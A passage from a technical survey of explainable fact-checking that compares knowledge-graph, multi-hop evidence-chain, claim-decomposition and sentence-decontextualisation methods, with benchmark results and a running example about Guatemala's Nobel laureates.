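A program that always gave the more common label would score 51.35%, and BERT scored almost 14 points higher without any evidence. Kim and colleagues had expected BERT to draw on patterns in the wording of the claims or on facts memorised from Wikipedia, the source of DBpedia's data. BERT even beat GEAR on multi-hop claims, because GEAR often retrieved the wrong part of the graph.

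DARE uses one small language model, Qwen3-8B, as retriever, reasoner and controller. The retriever selects triples. The reasoner writes one argument that the evidence supports the claim and another that the evidence refutes it, and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. If the two confidences differ by at least 0.5, the controller compares the arguments and gives the verdict. Otherwise the program adds the newly found entities to its search and begins another round, up to a total of five.

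When Li and colleagues removed the two-sided argument, accuracy fell by 24.92 points to 63.20%, because the model accepted claims too readily. ChatGPT had reached 68.48% with no evidence, so a model given relevant triples can still do worse than another model given none. Li and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not evaluate the arguments or the selected triples as explanations.

### Extracting triples from text

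A system can also build a small graph from text while checking a claim. In *Zero-Shot Fact-Checking with Semantic Triples and Knowledge Graphs*, Yuan and Vlachos (2023) extract triples from both the claim and the evidence. An entailment model compares each claim triple with each evidence triple, and the program discards uncertain results and combines the rest into one label per claim triple. A fixed rule then gives the verdict. The claim is refuted if any of its triples is refuted. If none is refuted but at least one is undecided, the verdict is *not enough information*. Otherwise, the claim is supported.

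This method reached 61.30% on FEVER, compared with 58.12% for the same entailment model without triples and 80.24% for a system trained on FEVER. On FEVER 2.0, whose claims researchers wrote to fool trained systems, it scored 73.34% and the trained system scored 63.4%. Yuan and Vlachos did not test explanations, but the fixed rule lets a reader see which triple decided the verdict. The method is poorly suited to the Guatemala claim because it compares evidence triples one at a time. Neither Asturias's nationality nor his prize alone entails the claim, so the likely verdict is *not enough information*.

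Two unrelated systems from 2025 are both called GraphCheck. Jeon and Lee (2025), in *GraphCheck*, turn only the claim into a graph, with placeholders for people and things the claim does not name. "A writer from Guatemala has won a Nobel Prize" would become two triples about an unknown writer. The program searches documents, fills in a name such as Asturias, and checks each completed triple against retrieved text. It labels the claim as supported only if the text supports every triple.

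The program can reject a true claim if it misidentifies something the claim refers to. One example in the paper mentions a musician in a group called Tall Birds who also plays in a band from Issaquah, Washington. The program chose the wrong person when it looked for the musician first, but identified both the musician and the band correctly when it looked for the band first. It therefore tries up to five search orders and accepts the claim if any of them works, which presumably also gives false claims more chances to pass.

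*GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extracts graphs from both the claim and a source document. A neural network turns each graph into a list of numbers, and a language model receives these lists along with the full text. With Llama 3.3 70B as the language model, the graphs raised average balanced accuracy on seven test sets from 65.3% to 71.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims, so a system gains nothing by always choosing the more common label. The gains came mainly on long documents. On PubHealth, which has short texts, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 73.6%.

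### An existing graph or an extracted one

An existing graph already stores facts from many documents in a standard form, so one search can combine them. It is relatively clean but still contains errors. *HybridFC* cites estimates that about 20% of DBpedia's assertions are false. The graph also goes out of date. FactKG uses a version of DBpedia from October 2015, so it cannot be used to settle a claim about a prize awarded after that.

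The larger problem is missing information. In ClaimVer's test set, 1,068 of the 1,677 claims have the label *extrapolatory*, meaning the retrieved triples were not enough to judge them. Retrieval may have failed for some of these claims, but the passages favoured the method, because Dammu and colleagues had kept only those that mention at least two Wikidata entries.

A graph extracted from text can cover whatever the text states, including recent news, but the extraction may omit important details. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a small model extracted triples from a document about a cancelled exam but left out the day and the reason for the cancellation. The final verdict was wrong, even though the language model also had the document. Chen and colleagues conclude that an incomplete graph can mislead the model when the text is long, and they know of no reliable way to measure the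 quality of an extracted graph.

A model can also fill a gap by predicting the missing triple. In an example from Yuan and Vlachos, the claim is that Ron Underwood reviewed the film *The Adventures of Pluto Nash*. The evidence describes him as its director, but the extraction program missed this, so the verdict was *not enough information*. A second model, trained on Wikidata and Wikipedia text, supplied the probable triple "directed by", and the verdict changed to *refuted*. The new verdict agrees with the dataset, but it assumes that nobody reviews a film they directed. A reader should also know that the decisive triple is a prediction, even though it happens to be correct here.

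Some designs combine a knowledge graph with web text. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026), for example, treats the two as a single body of evidence. Web text can fill gaps in the graph, but its reliability varies much more.

### When a missing triple looks like a refutation

Suppose the graph records Asturias's prize but not his nationality, and has no entry for Menchú. Retrieval from Guatemala returns triples about its capital, neighbours and UN membership. The language model might answer, "No triple links Guatemala to a laureate, so the claim is refuted." The right verdict is *not enough information*. The answer accurately describes what the model received, and many readers would find it convincing.

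A published example from DARE contains a milder form of this error. The claim is that Aaron Boogaard was from Canada, where French is one of the languages. The first round found his birthplace but no triple about French. The model gave the supporting side a confidence of 0.55 and the refuting side 0.45 because the statement about language was unverified, although nothing contradicted it. The second round found the missing triple, the scores changed to 0.95 and 0.10, and DARE correctly accepted the claim.

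If the graph had lacked that triple, more rounds would not have found it. DARE's formula also keeps each side's highest score from any round, so the early 0.45 should have remained. The final difference would then have been 0.50, just enough to stop the search, rather than the 0.85 given in the example. An earlier system called PGR, which has GPT-4o write a small program to search the graph, could not match the word "from" in the same claim to a relation and returned "false".

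DARE labels every claim *supported* or *refuted*, so it has no correct label for a claim that the graph neither supports nor refutes. Both GraphCheck systems use a broader negative label, *not supported* or *unsupport*, which a reader could easily take to mean "false".

FactKG rewards the mistake of treating a missing triple as a refutation. Kim and colleagues made refuted "existence" claims by giving an entity a relation that did not belong to it. If a claim says that a company had a parent company, often the only sign that it is false is that the graph lists none. A cautious system that answered *not enough information* would be marked wrong.

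One remedy is to give the model an explicit rule. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), a paper on the encyclopedic knowledge of language models, allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. For example, the model may refute a claim that gives 1850 as a founding date if the evidence gives 1920, but it must answer "insufficient" if the evidence has no date. According to the paper, a model without this rule will label too many claims false.

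### Scoring medical claims by formula

Medicine has unusually large graphs, and a wrong verdict there can do real harm. FAITH, the system that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, describe, checks answers that language models give to medical questions. GPT-4o extracts claims from an answer, and the program links them to the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of more than 3 million medical concepts. It then finds the shortest path between the two concepts in each claim. No language model reads the path. A formula scores it instead:

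score = *S* / [Σ *e*<sup>100 × PR</sup>/*u* + 1/*u*<sub>last</sub>]

*S* is the average similarity in meaning between the relations on the path and the claim's relation. PR measures how central an intermediate concept is in the graph, and *u* measures how closely a relation on the path is associated with the claim's relation. The sum has one term for each intermediate concept, so longer paths and paths through very general concepts score lower. For a direct link, the score is *S* × *u*<sub>last</sub>. The score for the whole answer is the average of its claims' scores.

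FAITH labels a claim "unverifiable" and sets it aside if it cannot match both of the claim's concepts to the graph, which avoids treating a missing entry as a refutation. But the overall score covers only the remaining claims, so an answer could score well even if its most dangerous statement was never checked. Results got worse when Zhou and colleagues deleted 20% of the graph's concepts or added 20% false links.

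Twenty clinicians each rated five answers. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with their ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For answers with factual faults, the clinicians also marked the single worst claim. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. In 83.6% of cases, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring ones, though this is less impressive if an answer contains only six or seven claims. Zhou and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with medical opinion. The test shows that the scores can direct readers to likely errors, but not that readers understood the paths or made better decisions with them.

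### Whether the model used the path

The systems differ in what produces the verdict or score, and so in how much a displayed path can explain.

| System | Source of the triples | What produces the verdict or score | Evaluation of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dammu and colleagues, ClaimVer | Wikidata | A language model | Word overlap with GPT-4's answers |
| Li and colleagues, DARE | DBpedia | A language model, after arguments for and against | None |
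| Yuan and Vlachos | Claim and evidence text, with predicted triples for gaps | An entailment model for each triple, then a fixed rule | None |
| Jeon and Lee, GraphCheck | The claim, with names filled in from documents | A language model for each triple, then a fixed rule | None |
| Chen and colleagues, GraphCheck | Claim and document text | A language model that also reads the full text | A case study without human judges |
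| Zhou and colleagues, FAITH | Medical knowledge graph | A formula | Comparison with claims that clinicians marked as wrong |

In ExFaKT's automatic checker, the score comes from the traces. In FAITH, too, a different path generally gives a different score. In ClaimVer and DARE, the language model can use its parametric knowledge as well as the triples. DARE's prompt even includes an instruction to "rely on your internal knowledge" when the triples are irrelevant. If filtering kept only the path through the UN, the model could still answer "supported" from its parametric knowledge about Asturias, and the program would display a path that had nothing to do with the verdict.

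Kim and colleagues call their graph evidence "fully interpretable" because a reader can inspect the retrieved paths and recognise the reason for the verdict. However, when their retrieval program finds no path between the entities in a claim, it picks a path at random. The classifier still gives a verdict, and a reader may well see a reason for it in the random path.

Chen and colleagues display the weights that the neural network encoding their graph assigns to its links. In their case study about a COVID-19 vaccine, the links with high weights are the ones a person would need to check the claim. But the verdict comes from a language model that reads both the encoded graph and the full document, and the weights don't show how much it relied on either.

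The two-stage version of Jeon and Lee's system first asks the language model for a direct verdict from retrieved documents, and builds a graph only if the model does not accept the claim. In a test on 4,000 claims, it accepted 1,985 at the first stage, so it had no graph to show for them. Jeon and Lee believe that knowledge stored in the model's parameters helps at this stage when retrieval has missed a document. On claims that need four documents, adding the stage raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 55.84 to 63.13. When the researchers supplied all the necessary documents, adding it lowered the score from 66.58 to 64.46.

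Li and colleagues do not report how Qwen3-8B performs without the triples, so it is unclear how much of DARE's 88.12% depends on the graph.

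## Collecting evidence for a claim from several documents

An evidence chain joins facts that settle a claim only when combined, as a path in a knowledge graph does, except that its facts are sentences, often from different documents. Text covers much more than any graph, but it has no markers showing which sentences belong together, so a program has to find them, connect them and decide when it has enough. ProoFVer and ProgramFC also compute the verdict from the chain.

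### Searching one step at a time

Suppose a collection holds nothing about Menchú but has two useful documents for "Guatemala has won a Nobel Prize". One is an encyclopaedia article with the invented sentence "Miguel Ángel Asturias was a Guatemalan novelist". The other is the Nobel site's page on the 1967 literature prize, which names Asturias but does not mention Guatemala. A program might proceed as follows:

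1. It splits the claim into two conditions that one person must meet: being from Guatemala and having won a Nobel Prize.
2. It searches for people from Guatemala and finds the article on Asturias.
3. It takes his name from the article, searches for "Asturias Nobel Prize" and finds the 1967 page.
4. It checks that the two sentences together meet both conditions, and discards everything else, such as a sentence about his years in Paris.

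Asturias is the *bridging entity*, the person or thing that connects the documents. His name is not in the claim, so a search for the claim's words may not rank the 1967 page above other pages about a Nobel Prize. The second step may also return many Guatemalans who have not won a Nobel Prize, in which case the program has to try several names.

The first step is harder than it looks, because the claim does not mention a person. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer example of this difficulty: "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop". Checking this claim requires comparing Aristotle's dates with the invention of the laptop, but nothing in the wording suggests that comparison. OpenAI's Codex, the language model used in the paper to split claims, did poorly on such cases.

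### Keeping a sufficient and minimal set

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, define the goal of the last step as finding a group of sentences that is sufficient, meaning that together they entail the whole claim, and minimal, meaning that none of them is redundant. Their program uses a language model to classify each sentence as supporting the claim fully, partially or not at all. If no sentence is enough alone, the program tries pairs of partially supporting sentences, then groups of three, and so on, stopping at the first size that yields a sufficient group.

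In the Asturias example, the two sentences each give partial support and are sufficient together, while the sentence about Paris gives no support. If the collection also had a sentence describing Menchú as a Guatemalan winner of the Peace Prize, the program would return that sentence alone. It would never examine the pair, which is not the smallest group even though neither of its sentences is redundant. The reader would not learn that a second, independent chain existed.

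The group of sentences the program chose exactly matched one marked by annotators for 64% of the Wikipedia claims and 59% of the biomedical claims. When the same language model picked all the sentences at once, the figures were 46% and 24%. Li and colleagues treat these figures as measures of agreement with the annotators, who overlook some valid groups and tend to include extra sentences for context. These may help readers, since "He received it in 1967" means little without the sentence before it. The method is too slow for everyday use because the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of sentences.

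The set of evidence needed to reach a verdict is usually small. For *MiniVer-V* (2026), a dataset of 195 claims about short videos, annotators needed a median of three pieces of evidence from an average of 28. They needed more when the correct verdict was "insufficient evidence", because two or three sentences cannot show that the rest of the evidence contains nothing that would settle the claim.

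### Datasets that require several documents

Few claims in FEVER need evidence from more than one Wikipedia article, so Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) built *HoVer*, a dataset of 26,171 claims that need two, three or four. In the training and development sets, 10,178 claims need two articles (called "hops"), 7,919 need three and 4,074 need four.

Annotators began with claims that took two articles to check, then replaced names with descriptions taken from other articles. One claim originally said that Patrick Carpentier drove a Ford Fusion in a NASCAR series. The three-hop version replaced his name with "the Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season", so a program has to identify him before it can look him up. A four-hop version also described the Ford Fusion as the model of car that another driver, Trevor Bayne, drives.

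These changes make the necessary articles harder to find with a simple search. A word-matching search like the one used for FEVER found all of them among its first 100 results for 80% of two-hop claims, 39% of three-hop claims and 16% of four-hop claims. One version of the full baseline system gave the right verdict for 73.7% of claims, but it also found a relevant sentence in every necessary article for only 14.5% of claims. People managed both for 81% of a sample of 100 claims. A model that saw only the claims was right 63.7% of the time, so a right verdict on HoVer is weak evidence that a system has found the chain.

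HoVer has only two labels, *supported* and *not supported*, because annotators could not reliably separate refuted claims from those with too little evidence. In one example, the claim is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence concerns a 2010 film by the English director Christopher Nolan. The evidence seems to contradict the claim, but Bale could have made another film that year. When Jiang and colleagues had 100 claims labelled again, the new labels matched the old ones for 63% of claims when annotators chose among three labels and 90% when they chose between two.

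*EX-FEVER* (2023) keeps all three labels and adds written explanations, which HoVer lacks. It has 61,265 claims, of which 33,524 need evidence from two articles and 27,741 need evidence from three. The explanation for a supported claim has one sentence for each article, cut down to what the claim requires. For a refuted claim, it also points out the mistake, for example that an album came out on 21 November 1975, "not 21 December 1975". For the remaining claims, it names the missing information or states that there is no information.

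The baseline system first writes an explanation, then a classifier predicts the verdict from only the claim and that explanation. This classifier was right for 73.34% of test claims. A classifier trained on the human explanations reached 99.29%, which the paper presents as a sign of their quality. But the wording of the explanations may reveal the verdict, because a classifier that learns to look for "there is no information" can recognise one of the labels without checking any facts.

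### ProoFVer: a proof that determines the verdict

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) describes a system that writes a proof in *natural logic*, a form of logic that works directly on ordinary phrases. A neural network goes through the claim from left to right, replaces each phrase with one from the evidence, and labels each replacement with an operator that describes how the meanings of the two phrases are related.

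A finite automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by a fixed rule, then reads the operators. Its states are the three verdicts, and it starts at *supported*. The table shows where each operator moves it from there. The examples for alternation, negation and independence come from the paper, and the others are invented.

| Operator | Meaning | Claim phrase → evidence phrase | Next state |
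|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The phrases mean the same | "the UK" → "the United Kingdom" | Supported |
| Forward entailment | The evidence is more specific | "writer" → "novelist" | Supported |
| Reverse entailment | The evidence is more general | "novelist" → "writer" | Not enough information |
| Alternation | Both cannot be true, but both may be false | "short story" → "novel" | Refuted |
| Negation | Exactly one must be true | "short story" → "is not a short story" | Refuted |
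| Independence | None of these relations holds | "feeds" → "attracting" | Not enough information |

In the paper's main example, the claim calls a work a short story and the evidence calls it a novel. The proof has three steps:

1. The network replaces the first phrase of the claim with an equivalent one. The operator is equivalence, so the automaton stays at *supported*.
2. It replaces "short story" with "novel". A work cannot be both, so the operator is alternation and the automaton moves to *refuted*.
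3. It replaces a name with another name for the same thing. The operator is equivalence, and the automaton stays at *refuted*, which is the verdict.

ProoFVer can also draw on several sentences. When the proof moves from one article to another, ProoFVer inserts the name that links them as an extra step. On FEVER claims that needed more than one sentence, it was right 67.45% of the time, compared with 60.1% for a version that wrote a separate proof for each sentence and took a vote. It would probably still fail on the Guatemala claim, because replacing "Guatemala" with "Asturias" fits none of the operators except independence, which leads to *not enough information*.

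The verdict depends only on the operators, so the proof is faithful by construction. But the proof doesn't show why the network chose each operator. The network reads the whole claim and all the evidence before it writes the proof, so anything in them may influence its choice. In one example from the paper, the false claim is that a song "is mistakenly attributed" to DJ Fresh. The network matched this phrase with "is a single by", chose forward entailment, and so wrongly labelled the claim as supported. The proof shows which step went wrong, but not that the word "mistakenly" had no effect on the choice. Krishna and colleagues found this by removing the word and seeing that the operators stayed the same.

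The proofs used to train the network give another reason for caution. FEVER has no proofs, so Krishna and colleagues generated them with a program that took operators from dictionaries, Wikidata and hand-written rules. Where several sequences of operators were possible, the program kept those that led to the correct verdict, which it had been given. It then chose among them using records of how the annotators had altered each claim. Without these records, accuracy on the development set fell from 80.23% to 58.29%. A network trained on such proofs could learn to predict the verdict first and then pick operators that produce it, and the finished proof would look the same.

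Sometimes each operator is reasonable but the automaton combines them badly. For the claim that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy", the network marked two negations. The second cancelled the first, so the system supported a false claim, though a developer can see this fault in the proof.

Fifteen people, mostly researchers, tried to predict ProoFVer's verdicts. They were right 81.67% of the time when they saw proofs with the operators replaced by plain English, and 69.44% of the time when they saw the evidence alone. Part of the gain may come from having less to read, since the proofs came with only the sentences they used, while people given the evidence alone saw all five retrieved sentences. *QA-NatVer* (2023), a later system, chooses its operators by asking a language model questions, which makes the choice easier to follow but does not explain the model's answers.

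### ProgramFC: a small program of sub-questions

ProgramFC, the system of Pan and colleagues, turns a claim into a short program with three functions. *Question* returns an answer, *Verify* returns true or false for a simple claim, and *Predict* combines the results with "and", "or" and "not". Codex writes the program after seeing 20 examples, and a smaller language model, FLAN-T5, carries out the questions and checks. An invented program for the running claim might be:

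```
person = Question("Who from Guatemala has won a Nobel Prize?")
fact_1 = Verify("{person} is from Guatemala.")
fact_2 = Verify("{person} has won a Nobel Prize.")
label  = Predict(fact_1 and fact_2)
```

If the first line returns "Miguel Ángel Asturias", the program inserts his name in the next two lines. It searches for evidence separately at each step, so the third line can use his name to find the 1967 page. On four-hop HoVer claims, searching in steps raised the share of necessary paragraphs among the first ten results by 37.1% compared with a single search.

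ProgramFC improved verdicts most on claims that needed long chains of evidence. When the researchers supplied the right documents, it scored a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 66.75 on four-hop claims, compared with 58.08 when FLAN-T5 judged the whole claim at once. On two-hop claims, the scores were 75.65 and 73.69. When the systems had to find the documents themselves, ProgramFC's advantage on four-hop claims shrank to about two points. ProgramFC also took four to five times as long.

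The program's last line returns the verdict, so the program and its intermediate results faithfully record how the system combined the results of the steps. They do not explain why FLAN-T5 gave a particular answer. Pan and colleagues also ran ProgramFC without documents, so every answer came from parametric knowledge, but the programs had the same form. The best-performing version runs five programs and takes a majority vote, so a single program shows how the system reached only one of the five votes.

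### Splitting too much or too little

Splitting a claim can lose the connection that needs checking. If a program splits "Someone from Guatemala has won a Nobel Prize" into "Someone is from Guatemala" and "Someone has won a Nobel Prize", both parts are true, but they would also be true for a country with no laureates. Automatic methods tend to split claims finely. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compares ChatGPT's splits with human ones for 277 sentences. The number of parts differed for 66 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more parts in 48 of those.

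Splitting too little causes the opposite error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a system repeatedly treated a statement with several parts as a single unit and accepted it on partial evidence. *QuanTemp* (2024), which covers numerical claims, reports both errors in ProgramFC, although splitting still considerably improved results on QuanTemp's claims.

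Other studies have found little or no benefit from splitting claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four facts on average and found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy, at two to four times the cost. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the model checking the parts may not perform best when claims are split as finely as possible.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They split 399 rumours posted on Twitter during news events into 1,169 parts, and annotators marked the evidence for each part. Splitting clearly helped only when the model received each part with its own evidence. When the model received all the evidence with every part, as in many systems, splitting did not help and often made the results worse. Wrong verdicts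 on the parts also carried through to the whole claim, and they harmed the results more than verdicts of "unverified" did. The annotators matched evidence to parts by hand, which a working system would have to do automatically.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends checking each part against the original claim and discarding any part that the claim does not support. This check takes little extra work and removes statements the splitting model has invented. It would not have caught the bad split of the Guatemala claim, because that split only lost information.

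### Wrong names and missing counter-evidence

As in Jeon and Lee's GraphCheck, a wrong bridging entity can make ProgramFC reject a true claim. If the first line of the Guatemala program returned Gabriel García Márquez, the Colombian novelist who won the literature prize in 1982, the check on his nationality would fail. The record would faithfully show how ProgramFC reached its verdict, and a reader who knew that Asturias had won could spot the error at once. Other readers might take the record as proof that no Guatemalan had won.

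Pan and colleagues examined 300 claims that ProgramFC got wrong. For two-hop claims, 71% of the programs were correct and the error came from a wrong answer or check at one of the steps, but for four-hop claims, 77% of the programs were faulty. One claim was that Emery, a ghost town, is near a particular city close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program looked up which city is near Emery, then compared the answer with the city by the turnpike. Since a town can be near several cities, the program should have identified the city by the turnpike first and then checked whether Emery was near it.

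A chain may also omit evidence against the claim, even if everything in it is correct. The search for minimal groups has this weakness, because Li and colleagues left contradictions for later work and their program stops once it finds enough support. Altoe, Pinto and Pinto (2025), in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, guard against this by generating ten questions for each claim, five assuming it is true and five assuming it is false. For the claim that Wisconsin was the last state to start paying certain unemployment benefits, one question in the second set is whether any state started later.

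The answer to that question could refute the claim on its own. But the classifier that gives the verdict receives only the number of "yes", "no" and "unverified" answers in each set of five. It cannot distinguish a decisive answer from a minor one, so the system may find the counter-evidence and still give it too little weight.

### Accepting a claim because its most prominent part is supported

The invented claim "Guatemala has won two Nobel Prizes, both for literature" is only partly true. Evidence about Asturias and Menchú supports the most noticeable part, the two prizes, so a hasty reader might accept the claim without checking "both for literature". That part is false because Menchú won the Peace Prize.

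Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested whether language models make this mistake. They argue that older test sets cannot reveal it because the false claims in those sets usually contain an error in the most prominent part, such as a changed number. A model that checks only that part will reject those claims as reliably as one that checks everything.

They therefore wrote *compositionally infeasible* claims, in which the evidence supports the prominent part but contradicts a less prominent one. They began with true claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. For each claim, GPT-5-mini listed five facts from the source, three statements linking those facts and three conclusions. It then changed one linking statement or conclusion, but none of the facts, and wrote a false claim based on the change. One of the researchers checked the results and kept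 583 of 685.

In one example, a breast cancer trial requires a tumour larger than 2 cm and accepts only Japanese women. The false claim gets the disease and tumour size right but says that women of any geographic or ethnic background may enrol. A single sentence in the trial report contradicts this, so the example is more a test of whether a model checks every condition than of whether it can combine several facts.

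All eight commercial models rejected a smaller share of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones in all three domains. The drops ranged from 5.4 to 14.2 percentage points for clinical trials, 2.0 to 15.0 for tables and 4.8 to 26.7 for charts. The table gives percentages for four of the models.

| Model | Trials: true claims accepted | Trials: ordinary false claims rejected | Trials: new false claims rejected | Charts: ordinary false claims rejected | Charts: new false claims rejected |
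|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 94.1 | 88.7 | 92.5 | 87.7 |
| GPT-o4-mini | 86.1 | 91.1 | 76.8 | 87.8 | 63.4 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 86.1 | 86.6 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 60.6 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 94.8 | 83.1 |

With about 200 claims of each kind per domain, a drop of two or three points for one model could be due to chance, but chance could not explain a drop in all 24 comparisons. A smaller drop does not necessarily mean that a model checks claims better. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 also rejected nearly a quarter of the true claims about trials, and Liu and colleagues attribute its results to a general tendency to reject claims.

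When the researchers gave the models the five relevant facts as a list, the results did not consistently improve, so missing facts were not the main problem. Adding the statements that linked the facts did help, which suggests that the models had trouble combining what they had read.

Liu and colleagues also prompted Gemini-3.0-Flash to break each claim into parts and accept it only if the evidence supported every part. The model then rejected more of the new false claims, but also more of the true ones.

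## Rewriting an evidence sentence so that it makes sense alone

Suppose an encyclopaedia article on Asturias contains this invented passage: "Miguel Ángel Asturias was a Guatemalan novelist. Critics had long tipped him for the Nobel Prize in Literature. He received the prize in 1967." To check the claim "Guatemala has won a Nobel Prize", a system needs the last sentence, but that sentence means little on its own. A reader can't tell who "he" is or which prize is meant. Even knowing that it was a Nobel Prize would not identify the man, since the physicist Hans Bethe also received one in 1967. The sentence also doesn't mention Guatemala, so a reader who saw it cited would not know why it matters.

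The sentence is also hard for a program to use. It shares only the word "prize" with the claim, so a word-matching search may miss it, and an entailment model that reads it alone has no basis for a verdict. One remedy is decontextualisation, rewriting a sentence so that it can be understood outside its document.

### Resolving names and adding missing context

*Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) sets two conditions for a valid rewrite. A reader must be able to interpret the rewritten sentence without any context, and it must be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence in its context.

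The second condition covers what a sentence states but not what it implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and the answer is that its best result so far was reaching the 2018 final, the listener will conclude that Croatia has never won. A valid rewrite must name the team and the competition but need not state that conclusion. The definition also assumes that the time of writing stays the same, so a phrase such as "so far" can remain. Adding the date would be safer for evidence that a system stores and reuses.

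Choi and colleagues describe several kinds of edit. The examples here are invented.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or vague phrase | He received the prize | Asturias received the Nobel Prize in Literature |
| Complete a name | Asturias | Miguel Ángel Asturias |
| Remove a linking word | However, Asturias won | Asturias won |
| Add a phrase that specifies a noun | The winner | The winner of the 1967 literature prize |
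| Add a phrase that sets the scene for the whole sentence | Österling gave a speech | Österling gave a speech at the 1967 Nobel award ceremony |
| Add background | Asturias | Asturias, a Guatemalan novelist |

Only the background is optional, but in the running example it connects the sentence to the claim. Readers may therefore need an edit to see why a sentence is evidence, even if they can understand the sentence without it.

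Annotators could make 60% of the sentences in Choi and colleagues' training data stand alone by editing them. Another 31% needed no changes, and the remaining 9% depended too heavily on the surrounding text. One of these included the words "the metals' ratios are even greater", which continued a comparison with melting ice. These figures are probably too optimistic for fact-checking, because the team chose Wikipedia sentences likely to need only simple edits, after finding news and literary text much harder in a pilot study.

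Two of the researchers also judged 100 sentences, each rewritten by both their best model and a person. They found 67.5% of the model's rewrites sufficient and correct, compared with 78.5% of the human ones. The model relied heavily on the page title and sometimes failed to clarify names other than the page's main subject. For example, it would probably resolve "He" correctly in an article titled "Miguel Ángel Asturias" but might do worse with a sentence about one of his rivals.

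Readers seem to like rewritten sentences. In a study of answers to 150 questions, raters preferred a human rewrite to the original sentence 730 times and the original 426 times, with no preference in 364 cases. They also preferred the rewrite to the full paragraph. But the study measured only preference, so it does not show that the rewrites helped anyone judge whether an answer was correct.

### Too little context and too much

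Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, study how much context a rewrite should add. They work with claims taken from the answers of language models. For a claim *c* in an answer *r* to a prompt *x*, they write *I*(*c* | *x*, *r*) for its full meaning in context, and they set two criteria for a rewrite *m*:

- **Decontextuality:** when read alone, *m* must have the meaning *I*(*c* | *x*, *r*). It must therefore identify the people, events and circumstances uniquely.
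- **Minimality:** among the set *M* of rewrites that meet the first criterion, the best is argmax<sub>*m* ∈ *M*</sub> |*E*(*m*)|, where *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support *m*. In other words, it is the rewrite that the largest number of documents support.

One example is the claim that "she" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships, where "she" refers to Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because evidence about someone else with that name could appear to confirm the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" solves the problem. Adding her date of birth and club as well would make the claim harder to check, since many documents about her leave out those details.

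The table applies the two criteria to "He received the prize in 1967", using the invented passage and the Nobel site's page on the 1967 literature prize.

| Rewrite | Same meaning when read alone? | Amount of added information |
|---|---|---|
| Asturias received the prize in 1967 | No, the prize is still unclear | Too little |
| Miguel Ángel Asturias received a Nobel Prize in 1967 | No, the field is missing | Too little, though enough for the Guatemala claim |
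| Miguel Ángel Asturias received the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1967 | Yes | Minimal, and both sources support it |
| The Guatemalan novelist Miguel Ángel Asturias received the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1967 | Yes | More than necessary, and the Nobel page does not mention Guatemala |
| Miguel Ángel Asturias, who was born in 1899, received the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1967 | Yes | More than necessary, and the passage does not give his date of birth |
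| Miguel Ángel Asturias received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1967 | No, the prize is wrong | An error |

The third rewrite best meets the criteria. With that rewrite, a system would need a second sentence giving his nationality to check the claim about Guatemala. The fourth rewrite puts everything in one sentence but doesn't show that "Guatemalan" came from elsewhere in the passage.

Each detail added to a claim must also be supported by the evidence, so a wrong or obscure detail can cause the system to reject a claim that is otherwise true. Adding details to an evidence sentence instead lets it support more claims, including false ones if a detail is wrong. For example, if a model wrongly adds "Guatemalan" to a sentence about a Colombian laureate, the rewritten sentence will support the false claim that the laureate is Guatemalan.

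Gunjal and Durrett measured how often rewriting a claim adds unnecessary details that could make it appear unsupported when the original was supported. In one example, "The album was released in 2018" became a statement about a "compilation album". They then generated an article that supported the release date but did not mention that the album was a compilation, so it supported the original claim but not the rewrite. After checking cases by hand, they found such additions in 1.7% of claims with a cautious rewriting prompt and 9.6% with a looser one. The rate per claim is low, but a biography written by a language model may contain dozens of claims.

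Gunjal and Durrett also tested 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a document about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% without rewriting, 73.4% with the cautious prompt, 74.7% with their own method and 76.2% with the looser prompt. However, in a sample of 25 claims, the looser prompt added unnecessary information to 56%, compared with 24% for their method. The cautious prompt added none, but left 76% of the sample ambiguous.

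### Comparing the verdicts with and without context

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) argue in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that people cannot reliably judge whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. In one of their examples, "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but in the source he was discussing electric vehicles on a podcast. A fact-checking system could find that he opposes healthcare regulation and reject the claim, even though the source was accurate. By contrast, "the court" seems vague in a sentence about the decision to halt the 2000 Florida recount, but it can only mean the United States Supreme Court.

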